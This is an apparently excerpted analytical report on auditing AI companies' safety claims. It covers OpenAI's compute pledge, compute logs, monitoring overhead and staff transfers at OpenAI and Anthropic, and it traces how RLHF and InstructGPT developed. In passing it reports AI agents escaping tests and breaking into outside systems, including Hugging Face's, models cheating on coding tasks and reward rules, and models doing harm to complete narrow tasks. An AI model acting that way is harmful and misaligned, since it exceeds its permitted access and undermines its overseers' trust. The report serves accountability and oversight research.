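Estimates based on a company's own disclosures are not independent of the company. As a check, Epoch AI also made estimates from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, which was $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. The two methods nearly agree for the end of 2025, at 1.64 million by spending and 1.74 million by power. They differ widely for the end of 2024, at 506,000 by spending and 384,000 by power, though the error ranges overlap. The 384,000 comes from the current run of the model in the documentation and differs slightly from the 386,000 in the launch post. The spending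 check doesn't go back to 2023, so the 103,000 estimate rests only on OpenAI's rounded power figure.

### What a fifth comes to

The pledge is dated 5 July 2023, but the estimate of 103,000 is for 31 December of that year, so it is only a stand-in for the July total. It is probably too high if "secured" meant chips that OpenAI could already use. The fleet roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. If it grew that fast in 2023 too, which is a guess, OpenAI had only about half of the 103,000 in early July.

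| Reading | Total | Promised compute (H100-equivalents) | Share of end-2025 capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the end-2023 fleet, running for all four years | 103,000 | 20,600 | 1.2% |
| The same fifth, spread at 5 percent a year | 103,000 | 5,150 | 0.3% |
| A fifth of a July 2023 fleet half that size, running for all four years | 51,500 | 10,300 | 0.6% |
| A fifth including contracted chips, if these covered everything that arrived by the end of 2024 | 386,000 | 77,200 | 4.4% |
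| For comparison, a fifth of the fleet at the end of 2025 | 1.7 million | 340,000 | 20% |

These shares depend more on how the pledge is read than on the uncertainty about the size of OpenAI's fleet in 2025. 20,600 is between 0.9 and 1.6 percent of the end-2025 total across that total's 90 percent interval. The share today must be lower, because OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

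Whether "secured" includes chips under contract but not yet delivered makes a bigger difference. OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on long contracts, and "secured" arguably describes a signed contract better than a chip already running. If OpenAI had signed by July 2023 for everything it was using at the end of 2024, the promise was for about 77,000 H100-equivalents, almost four times what the 2023 estimate implies. That is probably an upper limit, since OpenAI must have signed some of those contracts later. The contracts and their delivery schedules would show the true figure.

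Altman's looser wording of August 2024 could mean a fifth of all the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025. That is about 340,000 H100-equivalents, more than 16 times the 20,600. People who remember the pledge as "20 percent of OpenAI's compute" are probably thinking of something like this larger number.

If the pledge was for chip-hours rather than chips, OpenAI could still meet it shortly before the deadline. Running 20,600 H100-equivalents for four years uses about 720 million H100-hours, which OpenAI's whole late-2025 fleet could supply in about 17 days. A tenth of that fleet, starting on 1 January 2027, would finish in late June, just before the four years end. If the pledge meant 5 percent a year, the whole fleet would need only about four days. An almost empty log would therefore not establish whether OpenAI will keep the pledge, though it would show that the researchers went without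 that compute for more than three years.

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic paid about $1.95 per H100-hour in 2024. At that price, 720 million hours would cost about $1.4 billion, and the version at 5 percent a year would cost about $350 million. OpenAI's reported cloud spending for 2024 and 2025 together was $23.1 billion.

The log also needs to record the type of every chip, because the auditor has to distinguish chips from H100-equivalents. An Nvidia GB200 chip counts as 2.53 H100s in these estimates, so about 8,100 of them would supply the 20,600 H100-equivalents. If OpenAI reported "20,600 chips" and they were GB200s, it would have delivered about two and a half times that many H100-equivalents. If the 2023 total counted older, weaker chips, comparing it with a count of newer ones would make no sense.

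### Auditing the figure

An audit of the pledge would begin with the compute total for 5 July 2023, because every percentage depends on it. OpenAI owns very little of its hardware, so auditors could check that total against its suppliers' own records of what they delivered and billed.

The invoices won't match the scheduler's log because a long contract usually charges for reserved capacity whether or not anyone uses it. The auditor therefore has to add the time chips spent idle or broken to the time they spent on jobs before comparing the two. Suppose a supplier bills for 10,000 chips over 30 days, which is 7.2 million chip-hours. If the log shows 6.1 million for jobs, 0.6 million idle and 0.2 million for repairs, 0.3 million are unaccounted for. That gap is about 4 percent of the bill, while a safety commitment worth 1.2 percent of this cluster would be 86,400 chip-hours, less than a third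 of the gap.

Dean and Larsen think their basic method is too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under great pressure to cheat, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, the error for OpenAI would have been about 105,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, slightly more than its fleet two years earlier. That may be tolerable under a cap on capabilities research, but it is too large to find 20,600 H100-equivalents of alignment work by subtraction. The auditor would instead have to ask OpenAI for a list of the jobs it counts as alignment work and check them one by one. A 6 percent error in the 2023 total, however, would change the promised amount by only about 1,200 H100-equivalents.

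The next record to collect is a list of refused requests, showing the date, the team, the chips requested, the chips granted and who decided. Slurm records jobs that waited because of a limit, but a request for a larger quota, like those Fortune (2024) described being refused, may appear only in budget meeting notes or a manager's reply. The list would still understate what the team wanted, because people who are repeatedly refused stop asking and plan smaller experiments.

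Changes to account tags need a separate check. In Slurm, a user can move a pending job to another account, and anyone who can write to the underlying database can alter old entries. The auditor can compare the current log with old backups or with the finance department's monthly reports from the time. The most important periods to check are the weeks after Fortune's report of 21 May 2024 and the nine days between the senators' letter and OpenAI's reply that July. Many tag changes have innocent explanations. Some of the Superalignment team's work, for example, presumably continued under other tags after the team closed, so the auditor would need a table matching old tags to new ones.

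The auditor can use the team's published work to check whether the old log is complete. In December 2023 the team released a paper on experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one. If the surviving log for autumn 2023 has no jobs that could account for those experiments, OpenAI has lost or deleted records from that period, and the auditor can't take low usage in the log at face value.

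OpenAI's list might contain hundreds of thousands of jobs, so the auditor has to take a sample weighted by compute, as Dean and Larsen would for projects. Imagine 1,000 jobs, of which 990 used 10 chip-hours each and 10 used 10,000 each. The 10 large jobs account for 91 percent of the compute, but an auditor who picked 60 jobs at random would have a better than even chance of missing all of them. Instead, the auditor can pick 60 chip-hours at random and examine the job that each one belongs to. About 55 of the 60 would fall in large jobs, and the auditor would look at some of these jobs more than once. If the jobs ran on different types of chips, the hours should be converted to H100-equivalent hours.

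If the auditor checks 60 independent picks and finds no mislabelled job, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that mislabelled jobs account for less than about 5 percent of the hours. If they account for a share *p* of the hours, the chance that all 60 picks are correctly labelled is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰, which is about 4.6 percent when *p* is 5 percent. In a claim of 20,600 H100-equivalents, up to about 1,000 could then have been used for something else. One mislabelled job among the 60 raises the limit to nearly 8 percent. Lowering it to 1 percent would take about 300 picks with no mislabelled jobs.

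Sampling the whole company's log for alignment work would be much less effective. If the pledged work is 1.2 percent of all compute, 60 picks would include less than one alignment job on average, and about half of such samples would include none. OpenAI therefore has to document Kwon's claim that the commitment covers teams across the company. An auditor can check a list of jobs that OpenAI supplies, but could easily fail to find those jobs without one.

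Reasonable people would also label some jobs differently. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a rule for sorting them. They would rather count harmless work as capabilities than let capabilities work pass as something else, since companies may reframe what they do to stay under a limit. They also treat activities that use little compute as negligible, which suits a sample weighted by size. Their rule gives a cautious figure for the safety share, which the auditor could publish beside a more generous one. The disputed labels matter only if OpenAI kept the pledge by one figure and broke it by the other.

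### Monitoring that adds 20 percent

OpenAI gave another 20 percent figure in August 2026, unrelated to the pledge. A month earlier, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and began monitoring its riskiest work with a new system. According to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026), the system adds about 20 percent to the compute used by the work it covers, and OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the extra compute.

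That 20 percent is a share of the compute used by the monitored work, so it can't be converted to a share of OpenAI's total compute without knowing how much work the company monitors. Even if OpenAI monitored all its work at this rate, monitoring would use 20 of every 120 units of compute, or about 17 percent.

The share of compute a company spends on safety depends heavily on whether monitoring counts as safety work. For example, a company might use 100 units of compute, with 3 for alignment research, 50 for work that is monitored, 10 for the monitoring itself (20 percent of the compute it covers), and 37 for everything else. Its safety share is 3 percent if only alignment research counts and 13 percent if monitoring counts too.

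The share including monitoring also rises when the company does more work that needs monitoring. If the company doubled the 50 units of covered work to 100, monitoring would rise to 20 units and total compute to 160. That share would rise from 13 to about 14 percent, while alignment research would fall from 3 percent to under 2. A company could report this as a growing commitment to safety even though its alignment researchers had received no more compute.

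The amount of compute that OpenAI monitors has probably grown since August. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, says that the company now monitors its frontier models in most internal and external deployment settings, including every internal deployment that uses tools. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to inference, meaning running finished models for users, and the other half to research and development. An auditor who multiplied all of the monitored compute by 20 percent could overstate the compute used for monitoring, because the August figure was for the riskiest work and checking ordinary chat may take far less.

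Most monitoring isn't research, and it is doubtful whether it counts towards the 2023 pledge. OpenAI could make a fair case for some of it. The Superalignment plan included using AI systems to help people supervise other AI systems, and a monitor that reads a powerful agent's reasoning does something similar. Developing such monitors seems to fall within the pledge, but running them around the clock on a product is more like security work. Proposals for compute disclosure also differ in how they treat monitoring. The sample log in Dean and Larsen's plan has a workload type for it, while Lifland's example categories are AI research and development, safety research and development, and external inference, none of which clearly covers it. An auditor can avoid the dispute by listing monitoring separately.

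### The shift of 5 to 10 percent

At the end of September 2026, Chen spoke to MIT Technology Review about the Hugging Face breach and its aftermath. According to a summary of the interview in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), he said that OpenAI now monitors all training runs and has moved between 5 and 10 percent of its computing resources from training toward safety work, "including monitoring". Chen is in a good position to know, but this is a paraphrase of a paraphrase and gives no baseline.

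The shift doesn't show what share of compute safety work now has unless we know its earlier share. Safety work would now have 7 to 12 percent if it had 2 percent before, or 15 to 20 percent if it had 10 percent. It's also unclear what total the 5 to 10 percent is a share of. The summary's wording, "computing resources", suggests all of OpenAI's compute. If Chen meant only research and development compute, and that is still about half of the total, the shift is only 2.5 to 5 percent of all compute.

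Monitoring alone could account for all of it. Suppose OpenAI's fleet has 100 units of compute, of which 50 go to research and development, and the company starts monitoring all of that work. Suppose also that the monitoring uses 20 percent as much compute as the work itself. If both have to run on the same 50 units, about 42 are left for the original work and about 8 go to monitoring. OpenAI could then truthfully say that it had moved 8 percent of its compute from training to safety work, without starting any new alignment experiments. This is only a reconstruction from two rounded figures, but it fits both, and Chen's mention of monitoring makes it more plausible.

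Five to 10 percent of the end-2025 fleet is about 87,000 to 174,000 H100-equivalents, or four to eight times the 20,600 that the four-year reading of the pledge requires. If even a quarter of the smaller amount went to aligning superintelligence, OpenAI would now be working at the required rate, though it would still have three years of shortfall to make up. So an auditor who wanted to credit OpenAI with keeping its pledge should look at this shift first, and would need the list of jobs it covers.

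Shares of compute can also change while the amount of safety work stays the same. In September OpenAI paused the training of its latest models. Suppose a company uses 50 of its 100 units of compute for training and 5 for safety. If it stops 20 units of training and leaves those chips idle, safety rises from 5 percent of the running compute to more than 6. Growth can also reduce training's share even as training increases. If a company doubles its fleet from 100 units to 200 and raises its training from 50 to 90, training falls from 50 to 45 percent of its compute. The company could call that a shift of 5 percent away from training, although it would be using nearly twice as much compute for training as before.

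Anthropic has published a figure that is easier to check. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes compute allocation as one of three measurements that AI companies should share with the public. According to Infobae's Spanish-language article *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, 6 percent of Anthropic's compute for AI research and development went to safety work, such as alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and evaluation tests. Safety work received 12 percent of the research compute that AI agents directed.

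So Anthropic's claim has a period, a total and at least some idea of what counts, which Chen's lacks, but it is still the company's own measurement. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic calls its figures conservative and warns that compute is an imperfect measure of investment in safety, since some safety research depends more on people than on chips. The total also leaves out compute used to serve customers. Epoch AI estimates that more than half of Anthropic's 2025 compute spending went to research and training, so if that still held in July, the safety share of all its compute was between 3 and 6 percent.

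Anthropic reported only one week and chose which one. A week when a large training run was paused would look better than one when it was under way. Regular publication would mostly solve this problem, because a company can't arrange for every week to be a good one. To back up what Chen described, OpenAI could publish its allocation for one week before the July breach and one week after the shift, with the same definitions, the same total and a separate line for monitoring.

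## Job titles and staff lists: safety headcounts at OpenAI and Anthropic

Some safety research depends more on people than on chips, so companies and their critics also count staff. In August 2024 a former OpenAI researcher estimated that nearly half of the company's specialists in the safety of future AI had left. In 2026 Anthropic announced it was moving more than 250 employees, in several groups, to security and safety work.

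### Kokotajlo's count at OpenAI

In August 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported an estimate from Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 until that April. He said that about 30 people at the company had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning future systems that could do most economically valuable work, and that only about 16 of them were left. He didn't think those who left had coordinated, and described people as "sort of individually giving up".

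The article doesn't explain how he reached either number. It names ten people who had left, including Sutskever, Leike and the co-founder John Schulman. Getting from 30 to 16 takes 14 departures, so at least four are unnamed. Kokotajlo himself and William Saunders, who testified to the Senate the following month, may be among them.

He counted people who worked on controlling future AGI, whichever team they were on. He left out people who worked on the safety of OpenAI's current models, though Goldman notes that there were certainly some. The Superalignment team had about 25 members when OpenAI closed it, so either his figure of 30 included very few people from other teams or he didn't count all of Superalignment.

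Most of the named departures came after Kokotajlo had left, so he must have learned of them from the news or from friends still at OpenAI. He was also a public critic of the company. But a former colleague could list 30 people from memory, and his estimate is probably about right for the group he had in mind.

The day after the article came out, Goldman added a statement from an OpenAI spokesperson, who said the company was "proud of our track record" on safe systems and agreed that "rigorous debate" about risk was crucial. The spokesperson neither disputed Kokotajlo's numbers nor offered others. The lack of a denial only weakly supports his estimate, because companies often decline to discuss staff numbers even when a critic has them wrong.

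The estimate also leaves out anyone who joined after the original 30. If OpenAI hired ten AGI safety researchers in the same months, it had 26 in August, and Kokotajlo's statement would still be true. An auditor should ask how many of the original 30 remained and how many people were doing the work in August. The auditor would also need departure rates for other research teams. If a third of OpenAI's other researchers had left too, the loss of 14 of 30 people in about eight months would be weaker evidence of a problem specific to safety.

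Comparing OpenAI staff lists from January and August 2024 would quickly confirm the departures, but it would be much less useful for finding out what the remaining 16 were doing. Kokotajlo said that some of them had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects, so a list sorted by team would show nobody in Superalignment and might show an alignment researcher under a product group. Job titles wouldn't help either, because OpenAI calls most of its researchers and engineers "member of technical staff".

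### Anthropic's transfers in August and November

At the end of July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, it blamed poor operational security and two alignment problems. The alignment problems were motivated reasoning and the models' willingness to do harmful things to complete a narrow task. According to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, Anthropic said it was temporarily reassigning 150 product engineers to work primarily on security.

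An engineer seconded, or lent, to another team usually keeps the old title and often the old manager. A staff list from September might therefore still have shown 150 product engineers, and an auditor who relied on it would wrongly conclude that nobody had moved. "Primarily" could mean anything over half of a person's time, so 150 engineers could have done the work of between about 75 and 150 full-time people.

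Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced more transfers on 30 November. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes principles for a law on the most advanced AI and describes voluntary steps that Anthropic has taken. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to projects on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Most came from the teams for pre-training (the first and largest stage of training a model), reinforcement learning (a later stage that rewards a model for good results) and inference. Anthropic was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders.

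The announcements add up to at least 270 people, assuming nobody is counted twice and none of the August group has gone back to product work. Probably few people are counted twice, since the August engineers came from product teams and most of the earlier November group came from teams that train and run models. It is harder to guess whether the August secondments were still in force.

News outlets also disagree about whether the latest transfer has happened. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic has reassigned more than 100 employees from its main capabilities teams. Mathur says the move is under way, while Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* says it has yet to happen. Comparing a staff list dated 30 November with one from a few weeks later would show whether the employees had moved.

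The transfers might not last. Diario TI reports that Amodei presents Anthropic's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic has also delayed pre-training of its next model from November to January, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company is using the extra six weeks to move technical staff. Pre-training specialists presumably have less to do during the delay, so lending them to safety projects disrupts Anthropic's other work less than usual. Their old teams will want them back when the run begins. An auditor should check how many people on the November list are still doing safety work in, say, March 2027.

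It would also help to know whether Anthropic replaced the people who moved. If 100 researchers moved from capabilities to safety and Anthropic hired 100 others to fill their old jobs, safety work would gain 100 people without capabilities work shrinking.

### Security, product safety and alignment

Security staff protect a company's systems, above all its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. Product safety staff try to stop people from using current models to do harm. Alignment research is separate from both, but the boundaries are blurry. For example, a sandbox that stops a model from escaping is both a security measure and a safeguard against misalignment. All of this work can count as safety work because of its purpose, but much of it isn't research.

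In job advertisements, "safety" now covers a wide range of work. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm*, reported in July that Anthropic was hiring analysts to prevent its AI from helping anyone build a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. That work is important, but including these analysts in a count of safety researchers would tell outsiders very little about a company's work on alignment.

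Much of what Anthropic described in November is security work. The company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and begun replacing outside software with its own. If Anthropic put 90 of the 100 transferred employees on projects like these and only 10 on alignment, Amodei's description of the move would still fit. So the auditor needs to know how many people went to each of the four destinations.

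Even a full list of the people who joined alignment projects would leave some doubt about the safety headcount. Anthropic's *Alignment* page describes a team that tests whether models stay honest and harmless, builds training environments, and works on the "ideal persona" for Claude, its AI assistant. The persona work is almost certainly dual-purpose.

Mathur reports that Anthropic is also improving its reinforcement learning environments (the simulated tasks on which a model trains) to improve alignment. Suppose an engineer built such environments for the reinforcement learning team in October and for an alignment project in December. She may now be designing tasks that teach the model not to cheat, which would be a real change, or she may be finishing the same coding tasks for a different manager, in which case Anthropic has relabelled her work. Her title, team and the published headcount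 would be the same in both cases.

### What the Summer 2026 index collects

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published its *AI Safety Index* in July 2026. The index grades nine AI companies on their safety practices. Its survey asks companies to name each team focused mainly on technical safety research, describe the team's work and estimate its technical staff in full-time equivalents, where two half-time staff count as one. Companies must separate immediate product safety, such as filters against misuse, from forward-looking research.

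Five companies returned the survey, but only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a headcount. It reported "10+" people in its Safety Center, all working on immediate product safety. OpenAI named two leaders and eight subteams and projects, such as interpretability and tests for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic named alignment science, interpretability, its red team (which attacks Anthropic's models to find weaknesses) and safeguards, "and more". Meta also named its teams. The published table shows no answer from Google DeepMind.

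The institute combined the survey with public material that it collected until 3 June 2026, and seven outside experts graded the companies. Its summary of the method mentions no check of survey answers against payroll or staff lists. There was hardly anything to check, but a company that had answered "200" would apparently not have been asked for evidence. For companies that don't return the survey, reviewers have only public material. The index states that there is "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI, which could be true whether a company has no such team or has one it never talks about.

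Anthropic could more easily support its later claims if it had given the number of people in each team by June. It could then answer the same question this winter, and anyone could compare the two answers. With 100 more people on safety projects, the total should be about 100 higher, apart from ordinary hiring and departures. The institute asks largely the same questions in each edition, so this comparison would be possible for any company that gave a number twice.

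### Part-time safety work

Under the survey's instructions, companies also count each person once, under that person's main team. This prevents double counting but gives odd results when people split their time between teams.

Suppose 100 people at a company have safety titles and spend 60 percent of their time on safety research and the rest on product launches, hiring and meetings. Another 300 people on other teams spend 10 percent of their time on safety research. The total is 90 full-time equivalents, 60 from the titled group and 30 from the other teams. Under the survey's rule, the company would probably report 100, the number of people on its safety teams, or 60 if it took "full-time equivalent" literally.

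The headcount of 100 is close to the total of 90 only by coincidence. If a product launch cut the titled group's share of time on safety research to 30 percent, the total would fall to 60 while the headcount stayed at 100. If the company then gave safety titles to the other 300 people, the headcount would rise to 400 without anyone doing more safety research.

The 300 people outside the safety teams are also the hardest to measure. If they spend 5 percent of their time on safety instead of 10, the total is 75, and if they spend 15 percent, it is 105. The same five-point error for the titled group would change the total by only five people. So the auditor most needs time records from engineers outside the safety teams, who are the least likely to have kept them.

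Transfers raise a similar problem. If 100 people who spent 10 percent of their time on safety move to safety projects and spend 60 percent of their time there, the company can accurately say it moved 100 people, but it has gained 50 full-time equivalents.

### Following a person through the records

Five kinds of record would show whether someone like the engineer who builds training environments really changed jobs.

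| Record | Sign of a real move | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Dated staff lists | The person is on a different team a month later | A secondment may not appear, and a new title may be the only change |
| Reporting lines | The person answers to someone who runs safety projects | A whole team can move under the safety chief and carry on as before |
| Time records approved by a manager | Most of the person's weeks go to named safety projects | People fill them in from memory, and the manager may know which answer the company wants |
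| Code and job activity | The person works on different code and charges jobs to a different account tag | Senior leaders write little code, and AI systems write some of the code under other people's names |
| Performance goals | The person's next review depends on safety results | Goals can be vague or months out of date |

Some of these records describe a person's position and others describe the work. When they conflict, an auditor should usually rely on the records of the work. An engineer on the alignment team's list who spends December changing the code that serves Claude to customers hasn't really moved to safety work. A product engineer on loan to the security team who keeps her old title and manager has moved if all her work is on access controls.

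Performance goals deserve more attention than they usually get because they affect pay and promotion. If an engineer moves to a safety team but her bonus still depends on the next model launching on time, she will probably put launch work ahead of safety work when she doesn't have time for both. Goals are also dated, so the auditor can see whether her manager rewrote them when she moved or only after somebody asked.

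Staff lists and performance reviews contain private information, so a company would have good reason to withhold the names. It could replace each name with a code that stays the same from month to month. The auditor could then follow employee 4071 from the pre-training team to the alignment team and back without learning their name, and could ask to interview a random sample of the people who moved. The company would have to let someone check the codes against the payroll to make sure it hadn't invented employees.

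Outsiders without such access can check much less. Public profiles on sites such as LinkedIn might have been enough to check most of the departures Kokotajlo described, since people tend to update their profiles when they change employers. Profiles are a poor guide to transfers within a company, because someone lent to another team for three months has little reason to change theirs, and someone with a new title may update it at once even if the work stays the same.

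### The federal rule on salary records

The US government has long had to check how people divide their time, because it pays part of the salaries of researchers who also teach or work on other projects. Section 200.430 in Title 2 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires an organisation that charges part of a salary to a grant to base the charge on records that accurately reflect the work the person did. These must be part of the organisation's official records, and internal controls must give reasonable assurance that the charges are right.

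The records must also cover all the work the employer pays the person to do, including work unrelated to the grant, and the shares can't add up to more than 100 percent. The same rule would help auditors check safety claims. If the alignment team claims 60 percent of an engineer's time and a product team claims 70 percent, at least one of them is wrong, but an auditor who saw only the alignment team's records wouldn't notice.

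Under the rule, an estimate made before the work takes place isn't enough on its own. A university can use one to make provisional charges but must review them afterwards and correct any errors. By this standard, Anthropic's announcement that it is moving more than 100 people is an estimate. To support it, the company would need to check after a quarter how much time each person had spent on safety projects, and change the figure if the January training run had drawn some of them back.

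The rule lets organisations choose their own system for recording staff time, so not everyone has to keep timesheets, although the government may demand signed activity reports from those whose records fall short. It also allows for the fact that teaching, research and administration at universities are often too mixed together to separate precisely. AI companies could fairly ask for the same tolerance. An engineer who fixes a training environment so that the model stops cheating on its coding tasks is doing safety work and product work at the same time, and those hours can't be divided correctly between the two.

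The standard has weaknesses even for grants, because the information comes from employees and their managers, who may misremember it or have reasons to distort it. But the government can demand its money back if the records are inadequate, and a false claim can lead to heavy penalties. A voluntary statement about safety staff doesn't carry these risks, though Anthropic has been a listed company since 19 November and could be liable if it misled investors, for instance in its share-offering documents.

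The rule's biggest limit for checking a safety label is that it assumes each project's purpose is already known. A grant states what the money is for, so the records only have to show whether the person worked on that project. Time records that fully met the standard could prove that an engineer spent 60 percent of the quarter on a project called "reward environments", but the auditor would still have to find out why Anthropic had started it.

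## Project charters: two alignment projects at OpenAI

An auditor who wanted to know why a company started a project would look first for its charter. The charters of the two OpenAI projects described here aren't public, if they exist. But the researchers explained their aims in papers, and public evidence about what happened next is enough to work out what an auditor could and couldn't learn from a charter.

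In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare an AI system's outputs, and the system learns from their choices. The method began as alignment research and became a standard part of building chatbots. In weak-to-strong generalization, a weak AI model supervises a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising future systems smarter than themselves.

### Learning a goal from people's choices

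Reinforcement learning rewards a system for good results, so somebody has to write a rule that calculates the reward. This is easy for a video game with a score, but hard for a robot scrambling an egg. If the rule is only roughly right, the system may learn to satisfy it without doing what people wanted. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had the system learn the reward from people's preferences instead. The researchers worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and included Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic.

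Their system starts by acting more or less at random in a simulation. The software picks pairs of one- or two-second clips of its behaviour, and a person chooses the better clip in each pair. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. It gives every moment in a clip a number and adds up the numbers. If the totals for two clips are A and B, it predicts that the person will prefer the first with probability eᴬ / (eᴬ + eᴮ). With totals of 2 and 1, that is 73 percent. If the person chooses the second clip, training adjusts the reward model to give that choice a higher probability. Meanwhile, the system trains to get as much predicted reward as it can, which produces new behaviour for people to compare.

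With 700 human comparisons per task, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning, which had the true reward, on eight simulated robotics tasks. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time.

One of their failures is more relevant to safety. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the goal. A system playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies.

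Christiano and colleagues gave more than one reason for the work. In their introduction, they mentioned concerns about "misalignment between our values and the objectives" of AI systems, and wrote that communicating people's real goals to those systems would be a significant step towards addressing these concerns. In their conclusion, they called the work "a step towards practical applications" of reinforcement learning. An auditor with only the paper could quote either sentence.

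### InstructGPT

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word of internet text, so it often failed to do what users asked.

The researchers hired about 40 contractors and trained the model in three steps:

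1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 trained on these examples. This dataset had about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. This took about 33,000 prompts.
3. The model answered about 31,000 more prompts, the reward model scored its answers, and reinforcement learning adjusted the model to score higher.

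OpenAI called the resulting models InstructGPT. In 85 percent of comparisons, contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's. The figure was 71 percent when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. Contractors also preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger.

The safety results were more mixed. On tasks where the answer should have come only from the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, against 41 percent for GPT-3. It produced about a quarter fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful, but this advantage disappeared without that request. When a prompt asked for something toxic, it was much more toxic than GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that its tendency to follow harmful instructions was perhaps its greatest limitation.

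They described the work as part of a "broader research program to align AI systems with human intentions". In a footnote they distinguished it by purpose from ordinary training on human data, as an auditor might. Companies do that ordinary training to make a model perform well on their own tasks.

However, most of their prompts came from OpenAI's customers, who had typed them into a web page for trying out earlier InstructGPT models. The researchers also made a business case for alignment. Training the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3. One petaflop/s-day is the computing done in a day by a machine that performs a million billion operations a second. The researchers concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on aligning existing models was "more cost-effective than training larger models".

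The method was already reaching customers when the paper came out, since Ouyang and colleagues wrote of alignment research on systems "being used in production in the real world with customers". By the end of 2023, OpenAI researchers were describing human feedback as a core part of training assistants such as ChatGPT, yet in July of that year AIwire had listed it as the first of three pillars of the company's alignment research.

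Compute is a poor guide to this project's importance. The final training run used less than 2 percent as much compute as GPT-3's, so an audit that sampled projects by chip-hours would probably miss it. Westover and Sheffield's 2026 rule for sorting capabilities work might also miss it, because the rule treats activities that use little compute as negligible. Both approaches are reasonable for detecting large-scale relabelling, but they work badly for a method that uses little compute to make a compute-intensive model much more useful.

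### Christiano's defence and the ChatGPT objection

In 2023 Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, defended his work on human feedback as alignment research. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI was to train it on people's judgements of its actions. He expected simple versions to have problems, because people can't judge the consequences of complicated actions and because a system might behave well until it could do irreversible harm. But around 2017 most researchers he spoke to weren't interested in those deeper problems, because they thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical. He wanted to get the basic method working so that people would start on the problems beyond it. Other proposals, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, use the same components.

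He also argued that the work had done little to speed up AI. In his view, training a model on examples of good answers worked nearly as well as human feedback, which somebody would have developed anyway once it mattered commercially. He made a "wild" guess that his work at OpenAI on human feedback and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

Critics replied that human feedback was the main difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, which by one estimate had 100 million monthly users two months after its launch. One critic argued that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft and added roughly $10 billion to investment in AI. Christiano credited ChatGPT's success mostly to its free and simple chat interface, and to better underlying models that the public hadn't yet noticed. He guessed that its release had sped up AI progress by one to four weeks, while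 the critic's estimate was closer to 8 to 16 weeks. Human feedback would account for only part of either figure.

The main disagreement was about whether companies had a good substitute for human feedback. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began behaving aggressively towards users in early 2023, the critic took this as evidence that they didn't, assuming Microsoft had trained the chatbot without human feedback. Others blamed poor training data. Neither side had Microsoft's training records, which could have helped settle the matter.

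The critics seem right that the method had a large commercial effect, though nobody can say how large. That doesn't refute Christiano's account of his purpose, but an auditor shouldn't rely on that account alone, because he gave it six years after the paper and in answer to criticism. Earlier records would be better. He says he first wrote about the idea in 2015, before he joined OpenAI full-time. He also says he planned to have the method working on language models in the first half of 2018 and then to build a prototype of amplification, in which people use AI helpers to judge tasks too hard for them alone. A 2017 project plan with amplification as the next milestone would be strong evidence of a safety purpose, because it is hard to see which customers would have wanted amplification.

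Christiano's reasons may also have differed from those of the managers who paid for the work. By his account, some members of the team later began applying the results to products, and that work grew into a separate team. A charter from 2017 would be weak evidence of the separate team's purpose. The auditor should ask for a charter written at the time of the split, or at least for whatever the managers wrote when they approved the split.

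Christiano did not think all work on human feedback was alignment research, and he wanted each project to be justified by an argument that it helps fix some important failure. A charter should therefore name the failure, because "make the model more helpful" could describe almost any improvement to a chatbot.

### A weak model supervising a strong one

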